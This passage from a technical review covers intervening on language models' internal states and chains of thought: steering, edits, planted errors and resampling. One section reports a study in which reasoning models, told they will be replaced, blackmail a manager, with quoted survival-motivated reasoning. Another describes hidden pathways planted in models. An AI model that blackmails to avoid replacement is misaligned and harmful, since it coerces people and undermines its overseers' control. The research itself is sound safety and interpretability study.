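DAS normally learns from a single signal, whether the altered model gives the intended answer, so nothing in its training favours natural states. Grant and colleagues added a second signal, the *counterfactual latent loss*. It compares each altered state h′ with a target c, the average of natural states that already have the intended values:

loss = ½ · (distance from h′ to c)² − ½ · cos(h′, c)

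The first term of the loss penalises distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training leaves the language model's weights fixed and changes only how DAS chooses the part to copy. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small amount of this loss brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

A second version applied the loss only to the directions that carry the variables, and used it instead of the usual training signal. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy was above 99 per cent with either signal. It also transferred better to classes that DAS had not seen. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on unseen classes. Lower divergence may not have caused the better transfer, because the runs also differed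 in which loss they used.

The remedy requires knowing which natural states have the intended values, and it penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike. Grant and colleagues note that reducing the distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and they tested the second version only on simple artificial tasks. The target can also be unnatural, because averaging natural states can produce a state the model never normally enters. In the three-unit network, the average of the two A states is the midpoint that the network fails to recognise.

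### How errors build up from step to step

During generation, each altered state helps produce the next one. Let e be the distance from the path the model would otherwise have taken. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing distance by g, and that the intervention adds d:

next e = g · e + d

With d = 1, the distance levels off at 10 when g = 0.9, but reaches about 1,160 after 50 steps when g = 1.1. The same small push can therefore be harmless or very damaging, depending on whether the model shrinks or amplifies earlier deviations.

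In an early example from image diffusion, the errors came from the sampler rather than from a deliberate change. *Diffusion Sampling with Momentum for Mitigating Divergence Artifacts* (Wizadwongsa, Chinchuthakun and colleagues, 2023) examines patches of unrealistic, oversaturated colour that appear when a sampler takes too few steps, uses certain fast numerical methods or applies very strong guidance. In Stable Diffusion, these patches almost always coincided with unusually large values in the compressed image that the model works on. Such values were very rare in images without artifacts. Very strong guidance can also eliminate whole modes, as described in "Why does guidance help image diffusion models at some noise levels and harm them at others?".

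Their explanation is numerical instability. In a simplified analysis, the most basic sampler multiplies each component of the error at every step by:

1 + δ · λ

Here δ is the step size, and λ describes how the model's prediction responds to that component. If λ = −10, a step size of 0.05 halves the error at each step. A step size of 0.25 multiplies it by −1.5, so the error changes sign at every step and is 58 times as large after ten steps. Faster methods that combine several earlier predictions become unstable at smaller step sizes. Wizadwongsa and colleagues reduced the artifacts by averaging each update with previous ones, which widened the range of safe step sizes. Heavy averaging in its simplest form also blurred images.

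A similar collapse can happen in text. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, tested MERA, which uses a classifier to adjust the steering strength at each token. On a set of refusal prompts, MERA made Gemma-2-2B repeat the word "here" over and over. MERA's average coefficient was 0.28 and its perplexity was 18.1, compared with 0.08 and 6.9 for a fixed-strength version of Contrastive Activation Addition. The researchers argue that strong pushes accumulate over many tokens, which would explain why similar strengths cause less trouble when the model produces only one token.

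The reported figures suggest that strength is only part of the explanation. On prompts about hallucination, MERA's average coefficient was almost the same, at 0.27, but perplexity was only 6.1. The steering vectors for the two behaviours may have different lengths, or the model may correct deviations in one direction and amplify them in the other.

### Does distance cause the damage?

*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes the usual explanation in its theory, that stronger steering moves a state further from those the model normally enters and the rest of the network then processes it less reliably. If distance is the cause, moving the state back toward normal ones should repair the output.

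The simplest repair is to restore the state's original length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tested this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Rescaling the state after adding a steering vector gave much the same behaviour and text quality as adding the vector alone. This is not very surprising, since layer normalisation already rescales the state before each layer processes it ("How does the effect change as steering gets stronger?").

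In a second test, to isolate the effect of length, the researchers turned every state until its cosine with the steering direction was 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, and then varied only the length. At this strength, making the states 20 per cent longer worked better than keeping their original length. Perplexity was about 1.8 times lower, and scores on the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points.

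The paper suggests that a longer state has more room for information other than the steered concept. If a state starts at right angles to the steering direction, turning it shrinks everything else in it to 71 per cent, and adding 20 per cent to the length brings this back up to 86 per cent. But lengthening enlarges the steered concept by the same proportion, so the balance between the two doesn't change. Another possible explanation is that later layers add about the same amount to the vector even when it is longer, so whatever they compute from the abnormal direction has less influence on the final state.

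*Clamping* limits how far a state can extend along the steering direction. In their study of random steering, Eshraghi and colleagues combined it with length restoration and a penalty on repeated words. Together, the three safeguards cut repetition to about a third and lowered perplexity. The researchers attribute the improvement to states staying close to natural ones, but they switched all three safeguards on and off together, and the penalty would reduce repetition even if every hidden state remained as abnormal as before.

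Vogels and colleagues' method applies, at each token, the strongest push that keeps the state within the range of 95 per cent of natural examples of the target behaviour. It measures distance relative to how much natural states vary in each direction, so it can detect some unusual combinations of values. But it checks only the main directions, which account for 40 per cent of the total variation, so a state could still be highly abnormal in the other directions.

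Averaged over three tasks and six models, this method corrected 55 per cent of the answers that lacked the target behaviour, compared with 32 per cent for the fixed-strength method. Its text was slightly less fluent, with a perplexity of 4.8 compared with 4.3. The two methods also differed in strength and in which layers they steered, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of staying in range. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, slightly loosening the limit tended to improve control.

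*Projection* removes part of a change instead of shrinking all of it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removes the part of a steering vector that most diverts attention from the tokens the model should focus on. This hardly changed the vector's length, and steering kept over 95 per cent of its effect. The part that disrupts attention can evidently be small compared with the whole vector. When it is, how far the change moves the model's state would be a poor measure of the danger.

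Some models also tolerate considerable divergence. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering had only a small effect on sound quality across its calibrated range of strengths. Distance and damage often increase together because both grow with strength, but none of these comparisons shows that distance causes the damage. The direction of a change seems to matter at least as much, since some directions affect later computation strongly and others hardly at all.

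### What can an altered state reveal about the normal model?

If adding a vector makes a model more polite, then the vector can control politeness. It does not follow that the model uses the same direction when it is polite of its own accord. Mishra and colleagues warn against a similar inference, from the success of steering to what a prompt could achieve, because steering can rely on internal states that no prompt produces. (Edited text does not have this problem, since the network computes every state from real tokens, but the text may be off-policy, as discussed in "Do models act on inserted content, ignore it or undo it?".)

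A common precaution is a control experiment. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered Gemma 3's state at two neighbouring tokens with three kinds of intervention. The changes were about equally abnormal at both tokens, but their effects on the model's stated confidence differed greatly. This is good evidence that the effect did not come from general disruption, though it does not rule out a hidden pathway that starts at the effective token.

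Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that such pathways cannot be detected from distance alone. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally until an intervention activated it. They could then switch the pathway off to see whether a successful intervention had depended on it. They ran 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, grammatical agreement and choosing "he" or "she".

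On the pronoun task, successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to produce states closer to their nearest natural neighbour than successes that did not. In pairs with one of each, guessing that the more distant state had used the pathway was right only 21 to 46 per cent of the time, worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking push change the answer, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one.

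Looking at what happens later in the network worked better. This test limits each later unit to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. When a pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges, the test picked out the right case 82 to 100 per cent of the time. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, as at (1, 1), accuracy fell to between 39 and 70 per cent in the three larger models. First moving the later activity towards similar natural examples raised accuracy to between 73 and 85 per cent in five of six combinations of model and task, but it stayed near chance in the sixth.

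Searching for an effective intervention makes the problem worse, because any route to the right answer counts as success. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more detectable planted pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising abnormal activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent, and DAS still succeeded in 87 to 89 per cent of cases. But when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry most of the real signal, at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes on this task depended on planted pathways, even with the penalty.

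Results were more reassuring in models without planted pathways. At most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions of the standard kinds relied heavily on later units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30 per cent on the grammar task when DAS could not use the most important directions. The same test had caught 80 to 94 per cent of the planted pathways that pushed single units out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that relied on abnormal combinations. Pathways that rely on abnormal combinations could therefore be common in ordinary models without showing up in these results.

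## When during a chain of thought does an intervention have the most effect?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and researchers disagree about which part matters most. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that the first step largely decides the outcome. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found that mistakes near the end do the most damage.

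An early change to a chain of thought can affect more of the text that follows, but the model also has more chances to correct it. Which effect is larger depends on the type of change. A model is probably less likely to undo an instruction than a mistake in arithmetic, so instructions should usually work best when given early. The question therefore needs separate answers for instructions, new information, planted errors and steering.

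### Instructions

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes inserting short sentences into a model's reasoning. One test placed the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" at the beginning, middle or end of the chain of thought. The model was R1-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The test questions included 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

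The sentence worked best at the beginning. When the prompt also contained a safety reminder, the model refused about 70 per cent of harmful requests with the sentence at the start, about 50 per cent with it later, and roughly 40 per cent without it. Placing the sentence later therefore gave only about a third of the gain. On a second set of 450 harmful requests, moving the sentence to the middle or end lowered refusals by 10 to 20 per cent.

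With the early sentence, the model still answered about 96 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with 98 per cent with the late one. A longer, stricter sentence at the start raised refusals by about another 10 per cent, but it lowered answers to harmless requests by more than 10 per cent. Moving the sentence earlier therefore increased refusals with a smaller loss of answers to harmless requests than making it stricter did.

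The paper suggests that a model becomes harder to redirect after it has reasoned at length in one direction. A sentence inserted at the end also has almost no reasoning left to influence. Both explanations fit refusals, where the model has to decide early whether to help. An instruction about the layout of the final answer might lose less of its effect by coming late.

### Telling the model to stop or hurry

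In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) let models finish their reasoning, then cut it at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of its length, inserted an interruption there and let the model continue. The problems included school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

In one version, the interruption ended the model's reasoning and required an answer. Accuracy was generally higher the later this happened, but the size of the effect depended on how long the models normally reasoned about the problem. On the AIME problems with the shortest normal reasoning, stopping early made almost no difference to the three main models' accuracy. It lowered accuracy on those with medium-length reasoning and made little difference on those with the longest, which the models usually got wrong anyway.

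Accuracy after a chain of thought is stopped early can overstate how much the model had worked out by then. On hard problems, the models often kept reasoning in the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they kept reasoning in code comments.

In another version, the interruption only asked the model to answer faster. On easy problems, accuracy stayed close to normal. On hard ones, it fell by up to 30 per cent, largely because the model sometimes gave up reasoning almost at once and answered wrongly. Wu and colleagues call this *panic*, and they count a case whenever the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1 per cent of the space it has left. These are the rates for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI:

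| Reasoning completed | Panic on AIME | Panic on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

On AIME, a request to hurry was riskiest in the first third of the reasoning, when the model had the least completed work to draw on. Timing made little difference on the programming problems. "Panic" was more common in GPT-OSS-120B (52.8 per cent) than in the smaller 20B version (30.7 per cent).

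A similar request can be almost harmless on easier problems, even at the start of the reasoning. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, when R1-Qwen-32B's reasoning on MATH-500 began with a sentence about not thinking too much, it became 23 per cent shorter, and accuracy fell only from 90.8 to 90.0 per cent.

### New information

To test corrections, Wu and colleagues changed details in each problem, then restored the original ones partway through the reasoning. In one case, the model started counting paths on an 18 × 18 grid before a correction changed the grid to 8 × 8. Each correction restored the original problem, so the researchers knew the right answer.

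Accuracy usually fell as the correction came later, with losses of up to 60 per cent. A later correction both leaves the model less time to respond and comes after it has done more work on the wrong problem.

Many failures had another cause, which the researchers call *self-doubt*. The model detected the correction, treated it as a possible mistake, and went back to the old version of the problem. When the correction came at the 30 per cent point, about 80 per cent of the resulting errors involved self-doubt. A second model, GPT-5, classified the errors and agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of the 50 cases they checked by hand.

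Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, confirming that the correction came from the user, solved the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on the harder tasks. (The section "Do models act on inserted content, ignore it or undo it?" discusses resemblance to the model's own writing.) With this sentence, GPT-OSS did about equally well on programming problems wherever in its reasoning the correction came, and its total reasoning never exceeded 110 per cent of the normal length. A late correction can therefore work, at least for a model that accepts it.

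Continuing after a correction usually took fewer tokens than starting again. But starting again with the right problem restores normal accuracy, so it is probably worth the extra tokens when the problem is hard and the correction comes late.

### Is an early error worse than a late one?

Liao and colleagues define the first step as everything the model writes before the first "Alternatively". In one of their data sets, this step averages 1,355 tokens, so it is a whole first attempt at the problem. Their evidence comes from three experiments.

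The first analysis involved no intervention. On AIME questions that R1-Qwen-7B solved only some of the time, final accuracy was about 40 per cent lower when the first attempt pointed to a wrong answer. Difficulty explains at most part of this gap. Hard questions make both wrong first attempts and wrong final answers more likely, but the gap was still 33 to 43 per cent when the researchers grouped the questions by difficulty.

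The second experiment began a new chain of thought with a correct, finished solution, minus the lines that stated the answer outright. In some copies, the answer was changed by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

| Model | Accuracy after the correct solution | Accuracy after the altered one |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

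The planted text is a complete solution, and its answer normally appears near the end, so the error comes early in the new chain of thought but late in the argument. This makes the result weaker evidence that early errors are decisive than it first appears. The correct copies also gave the model most of the solution, so the gap is larger than the harm done by the error alone.

The third experiment is a better test of a bad start. Liao and colleagues gave eight models 53 hard questions, each with a wrong first attempt written by R1-Qwen-7B. They had discarded any attempt from which R1-Qwen-7B or its 14B relative recovered. Even so, most of the eight models scored only 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they started from scratch, and the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored no lower. A bad start harms most models, but much less than the second experiment suggests.

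These experiments compare good beginnings with bad ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues instead compared early errors with late ones. They changed a single step in correct GSM8K solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, either by altering a number slightly or by reversing an operation, such as turning a plus into a minus. They then let the model continue from there.

| Error | Steps in the solution | Step changed | Steps left | Accuracy lost (points) |
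|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 2 | 2 | 14.6 |
| Number | 4 | 3 | 1 | 29.6 |
| Number | 4 | 4 | 0 | 51.7 |
| Operation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 17.9 |
| Operation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 56.8 |
| Operation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 44.0 |

The number of steps left seems to matter more than the number already completed. Reversing an operation in step 2 cost 44.0 points when that was the last step and 17.9 when another step followed. For altered numbers, the results come close to a simple formula, where n is the number of steps left:

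accuracy lost ≈ 52 × 0.53ⁿ

We would see this if the model caught nearly half of the surviving errors at each further step. When no steps are left, the altered line contains the answer, so the model has to notice and correct the mistake immediately.

An appendix to the same paper gives very different figures for altered numbers, with losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points at steps 2, 3 and 4. The loss is largest at the last step in both sets of figures, but in the appendix the steps differ by only 1.8 points. The often-quoted contrast between 14.6 and 51.7 points is therefore less reliable than it looks.

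Newer models show a similar pattern in longer tasks. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, turned 620 science problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns and introduced 13 kinds of disturbance. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. For several kinds of disturbance, a later position did more harm:

| Disturbance | Success lost, early (points) | Success lost, late (points) |
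|---|---|---|
| Different terminology | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| Different units | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Misleading method | 30.6 | 37.3 |

The kind of error mattered far more than its position. Presenting a correlation as a cause lowered success by 88 points on average. The number of misleading method suggestions also mattered more than their timing. In a separate comparison, one suggestion lowered success by 44.8 points and three lowered it by 72.5, while moving a suggestion from early to late increased the drop by less than 7 points.

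Lyu and colleagues also followed the errors from turn to turn. When a disturbance's effect spread beyond the turn where it first appeared, it lasted to the end of the task 83 per cent of the time. If models rarely correct an error, having more turns left does little to help them recover, which may be why a misleading method was nearly as harmful early as late. With false citations, 74 per cent of the failures appeared only two or more turns later, so a check straight after the citation would have missed them.

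### Why the error studies seem to disagree

Most of the conflict comes from different definitions of "step". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems average about 300 tokens, so a single "first step" as Liao and colleagues define it is several times longer than a typical four-step solution. An error in the last line of a short solution and an error in the answer of a first attempt can be the same kind of mistake, since both leave the model with a wrong result that looks finished.

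The type of error probably explains some of the remaining difference. A wrong number leaves the solution's plan intact, so the model can fix the error by redoing one calculation. A wrong approach affects everything built on it, so extra text may spread the error as fast as it gives the model chances to fix it. The model and task may also matter, since one study used an ordinary chat model on school problems and the other used reasoning models on competition problems. Separating these causes would require planting the same error at several points in long chains of thought from one model.

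Discarding bad beginnings early can save tokens with little loss of accuracy. Liao and colleagues generated 64 beginnings of 512 tokens for each question, scored them with a separate model, and finished only the best 16. A majority vote among the 16 answers was about as accurate as a vote among all 64, and the method used less than 30 per cent of the tokens. With R1-Qwen-32B, average accuracy was 70.1 per cent with 16 answers and 70.2 per cent with 64. Scoring the beginnings after only 256 tokens gave worse results, presumably because they contained too little reasoning to judge.

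### Steering a single token

A single intervention at the first generated token can make a model reason when it otherwise would not. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer GSM8K questions without explanation, and it got 24.5 per cent right. When they strengthened one sparse-autoencoder feature while the model was producing its first token, accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning reached 79.3 per cent but used 234 tokens per answer, compared with 83 for the intervention.

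Steering had much less effect when applied after the first token, and the effect soon disappeared at later positions. Steering ten features at once still worked at somewhat later positions. This is probably because a direct answer can be as short as three tokens, so a model that has written one of them may already be stating its answer. In one example, steering changed the most likely first token from an answer-like symbol to "Let", a common opening for a worked solution.

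The intervention helped only on tasks where reasoning helps. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same intervention left accuracy unchanged at about 28 per cent, and the step-by-step prompt lowered it to 21 per cent.

In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a steering vector to prevent harmful answers, using pairs of safe and unsafe continuations of the same prompts. They added it only at the third token of the chain of thought. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised the share of fully safe outputs on 273 harmful requests from 29 to 82 per cent. A simple classifier switched steering off for most harmless requests. With it, the refusal rate on harmless requests stayed at about 5 per cent, compared with 11 per cent without it.

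One experiment tested timing by adding the same vector at the same strength at each of the first nine tokens. The gains were much larger at the second to sixth tokens than at the seventh to ninth. An earlier sweep, which trained a new vector for each position, had suggested that steering the fourth token was almost useless. But the third token's vector worked well at the fourth, so the problem was the fourth token's vector rather than its position. Any timing study that trains a new vector for each position can mistake a bad vector for a bad time to intervene.

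The best position to steer also depended on what the model had already written. When the researchers forced the chain of thought to begin with neutral text, the best position moved to the fourth token after that text.

They then tested whether the gain came from the steering itself or from the token it produced. Inserting the steered model's next token, without any steering, gave about 98 per cent of the gain. Steering the model but forcing it to keep its original next token gave almost none. In this case, at least, steering worked by changing the text, a point that the experiments on prefix steering had left open ("Which tokens need steering, and must it continue to the end?").

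The best token for detecting a problem differed from the best token for steering, just as the best layers differed. A probe became steadily better at predicting unsafe output up to the fifth token, the last one tested, while the effect of the fixed vector peaked early and then declined.

Backtracking needs different timing, because the model must first have something to reconsider. Ward and colleagues' steering vector can trigger it, but their word counts do not show whether the model's answers improve. The experiments with planted errors suggest that backtracking is most useful soon after a wrong result, while the model still has steps left to repair it. At the wrong moment, it can lower accuracy. When Liao and colleagues made Qwen3-8B continue with "Alternatively" after a correct solution, it ended with a wrong answer 29 per cent of the time, although the missing answer lines may have contributed.

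### Percentages and events

Measuring position as a percentage of the chain's length makes it easy to average over many problems, but nobody knows where the 30 per cent point is until the model has finished. Wu and colleagues could cut there only because they had already generated the whole chain of thought.

The same percentage can also fall at very different stages of the reasoning. Suppose two chains of thought each have 4,000 tokens, and the model first proposes an answer at token 800 in one and at token 3,000 in the other. Halfway through, the model is checking an answer in the first chain and still looking for one in the second. Such differences are common. R1-Qwen-7B wrote about as much after a correct first answer as after a wrong one.

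When an intervention's effect depends on what the model has already decided, a semantic event, such as the first proposed answer, is a better marker for timing it than a token count. A correction to the problem should come before that answer if possible, and a request to check the work should come after it. In He and colleagues' experiments, the event was the first token of the answer, and intervening after it had little effect. A token count is more useful for a time limit or a computing budget.

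A program can watch for events while the model is running and intervene when one occurs. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* looks for fixed strings, such as the marker that opens the reasoning or the word "wait", and inserts a sentence when one appears. Such strings are only rough signs of a change in the reasoning. Liao and colleagues used "Alternatively" to divide their chains of thought because "Wait" was too frequent and ambiguous. The end of a paragraph is not a sufficient sign either, since Wu and colleagues got nearly the same results for Qwen3-8B when they moved their cuts there.

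Some chains of thought may contain no decisive event, and so no obvious single moment to intervene. In Li and colleagues' truncation tests, most responses on the MATH benchmark had no critical window.

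## Do models act on inserted content, ignore it or undo it?

A well-timed edit to a chain of thought can still fail. The model may continue as if the new sentence were not there, or follow it for a while and then return to its old line of reasoning. To tell these outcomes apart, we need to know what the model would have written without the edit. We can't learn this from a single chain of thought, because the model picks its tokens partly at random.

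### Measuring the effect of one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much a sentence matters by *resampling*, which means generating the rest of the text many times from the same point:

1. Keep the chain of thought up to and including the sentence, generate 100 continuations and record the final answers.
2. Cut the chain just before the sentence and generate another 100 continuations, each of which starts with a new sentence.
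3. Set aside the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the old one, and compare the answers from the rest with those from step 1.

Suppose a model is stuck on a maths problem and decides to work backwards. Resampling that sentence might give these results (the counts are invented):

| Runs | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| New sentence, same idea | 60 | 48 (80%) |
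| New sentence, different idea | 40 | 12 (30%) |

Over all 100 resampled runs, accuracy is 60 per cent, so the sentence seems to add 20 percentage points. But in 60 of those runs the model decided to work backwards anyway. Accuracy with the sentence is 50 points higher than in the 40 runs that began differently. Bogdan and colleagues call this second comparison, which excludes the 60 runs, *counterfactual importance* and express it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers. In this example the divergence would be 0.58, or 0.10 if all 100 runs were included.

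In 20 chains of thought from R1-Qwen-14B, on ten problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects on this measure than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, ranked calculations highest. A calculation changes the answer the model would give at that moment, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the calculation even if we delete it.

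### Ideas that come back

Step 3 checks only the replacement sentence, but the same idea may reappear in the model's output ten sentences later. Suppose it reappears in 20 of the 40 runs above, and 10 of those 20 end correctly, compared with 2 of the other 20. Accuracy is then 10 per cent in the runs without the idea, compared with 30 per cent across all 40.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied such returns in a fictional scenario. A model that handles a company's email learns that it will be replaced that afternoon, and that the manager in charge is having an affair. From each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. They then gave each sentence a *resilience score*:

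1. Cut the chain just before the sentence and regenerate the rest.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the removed one.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the score, cut the chain before the new sentence and regenerate again.
4. Otherwise, stop.

A score of 3 means the idea returned three times before it disappeared. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest scores in all four models, at roughly 1 to 4. Removing them completely hardly changed the final decision, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them changed the decision more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival probably did not drive the blackmail.

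The figures for complete removal should be treated with some caution because they come only from runs in which the idea never returned. A model that has decided against blackmail for some other reason doesn't need to plan it, so the decision may partly explain the missing plan. The low figure for survival statements is more convincing, since this bias would tend to exaggerate their importance.

Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought once may have very little effect, so we have to check whether the idea reappears in the continuation.

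### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues then tried to prevent the blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, suggested a pause or otherwise questioned the plan. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in other chains of thought. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

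Off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in the most extreme cases they eliminated blackmail. The results were similar in a second scenario about whistleblowing.

The researchers also classified the text immediately after each insertion. The table leaves out a third category, in which the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

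| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones but barely changed the outcome. So the model did not simply ignore most of them. It may have returned to its old plan later, or the new plan may have been no better. In one example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" made the model plan to stop the manager by using his affair instead of his passcode.

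On problems from the MATH dataset, resampled sentences had no immediate effect three and a half times as often as handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. But on a scale from 0 to 5, resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect than handwritten ones (3.84 against 3.49), so even within mathematics the two measures rank them differently.

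### Does the model prefer its own words?

A model has no record of who wrote a token, so the difference between how it treats its own sentences and inserted ones must come from the words they contain and how well those words suit that point in the argument.

Resampling changes both at once. In one example, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" came after a plain statement that only the manager could start the shutdown. There was nothing to be unsure about, and the model carried on. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" came after a guess that somebody else might have the manager's passcode. Doubt made sense there, and the model moved on to another plan.

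Sentences from the same model's other chains have its usual style but were written for a different context. They worked no better than handwritten ones, so style alone seems to contribute little. The choice of position does not explain the gap either, because the pattern was similar at random positions. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, and these still worked less well than resampled ones. They take this to mean that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw probability, though the agent may have chosen likely but bland sentences.

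Resampling may also have an advantage unrelated to wording. It can supply a doubtful sentence only where the model sometimes generates one, and at those points the decision may still be open. In a cleaner test, people would reword each resampled sentence, keeping its specific content, and insert the new version at the same place. If the reworded sentences worked as well as the originals, fit with the context would be the main cause of resampling's advantage.

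Text that fits can mislead a model just as easily. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Qwen-14B 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then put the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence was an obvious error.

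Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They measured *entropy*, which is near zero when a model is almost certain of the next token and higher when many tokens are plausible. In models trained as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower on their own text than on off-policy text. Five large models answered the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The gap was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters.

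Part of the effect came from an internal signal that tracks how unexpected the latest token was, and altering this signal changed the entropy. A sentence that fits poorly could therefore make the model less certain of what comes next, which would give it more chances to depart from what the edit suggests. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test this on edited reasoning.

### Recovering from unhelpful reasoning

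Models often fail to undo inserted text that they should reject. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) began the reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with one of four kinds of text: empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the right question. All four lowered accuracy, by up to 92 per cent of its original value.

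When asked, the models could usually tell that the inserted text was faulty. The large ones almost always recognised that an unrelated solution did not address the question, yet they continued from the same text when it appeared in their own reasoning. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an unrelated solution, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest model's. Two other model families showed similar trends.

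Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model on these short openings. In 16 of the successes, the model identified that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only in the final answer, and in five it reached the right answer by luck. In 28 of the failures, it carried on with the unrelated topic. It stopped to reconsider in 29 of the failures, but only to check details within the wrong problem. Backtracking words such as "wait" are therefore poor evidence that a model has undone an edit.

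Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when that text was a wrong solution or a complete solution to the altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy in these cases. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, compared recovery from errors in a model's own text and in foreign text. They took the first 100 tokens of a solution, had Llama 3.1 405B introduce an error, and let the model under test continue. These are the results for five of the seven models on GSM8K:

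| Model | Normal accuracy | Error in foreign text | Error in own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 24.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 46.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 39.0% | 41.8% |
| R1 | 96.4% | 87.0% | 89.3% |

Only QwQ, an early reasoning model, did much better with its own text. For the other models, the difference was under 5 points. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ resumed its usual self-checking only if the opening was in a familiar style. The comparison is imperfect because another model wrote the error even in the "own text" condition, and the two conditions contained different errors. Still, it gives little reason to think that models generally treat their own text differently.

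### Right answers after wrong reasoning

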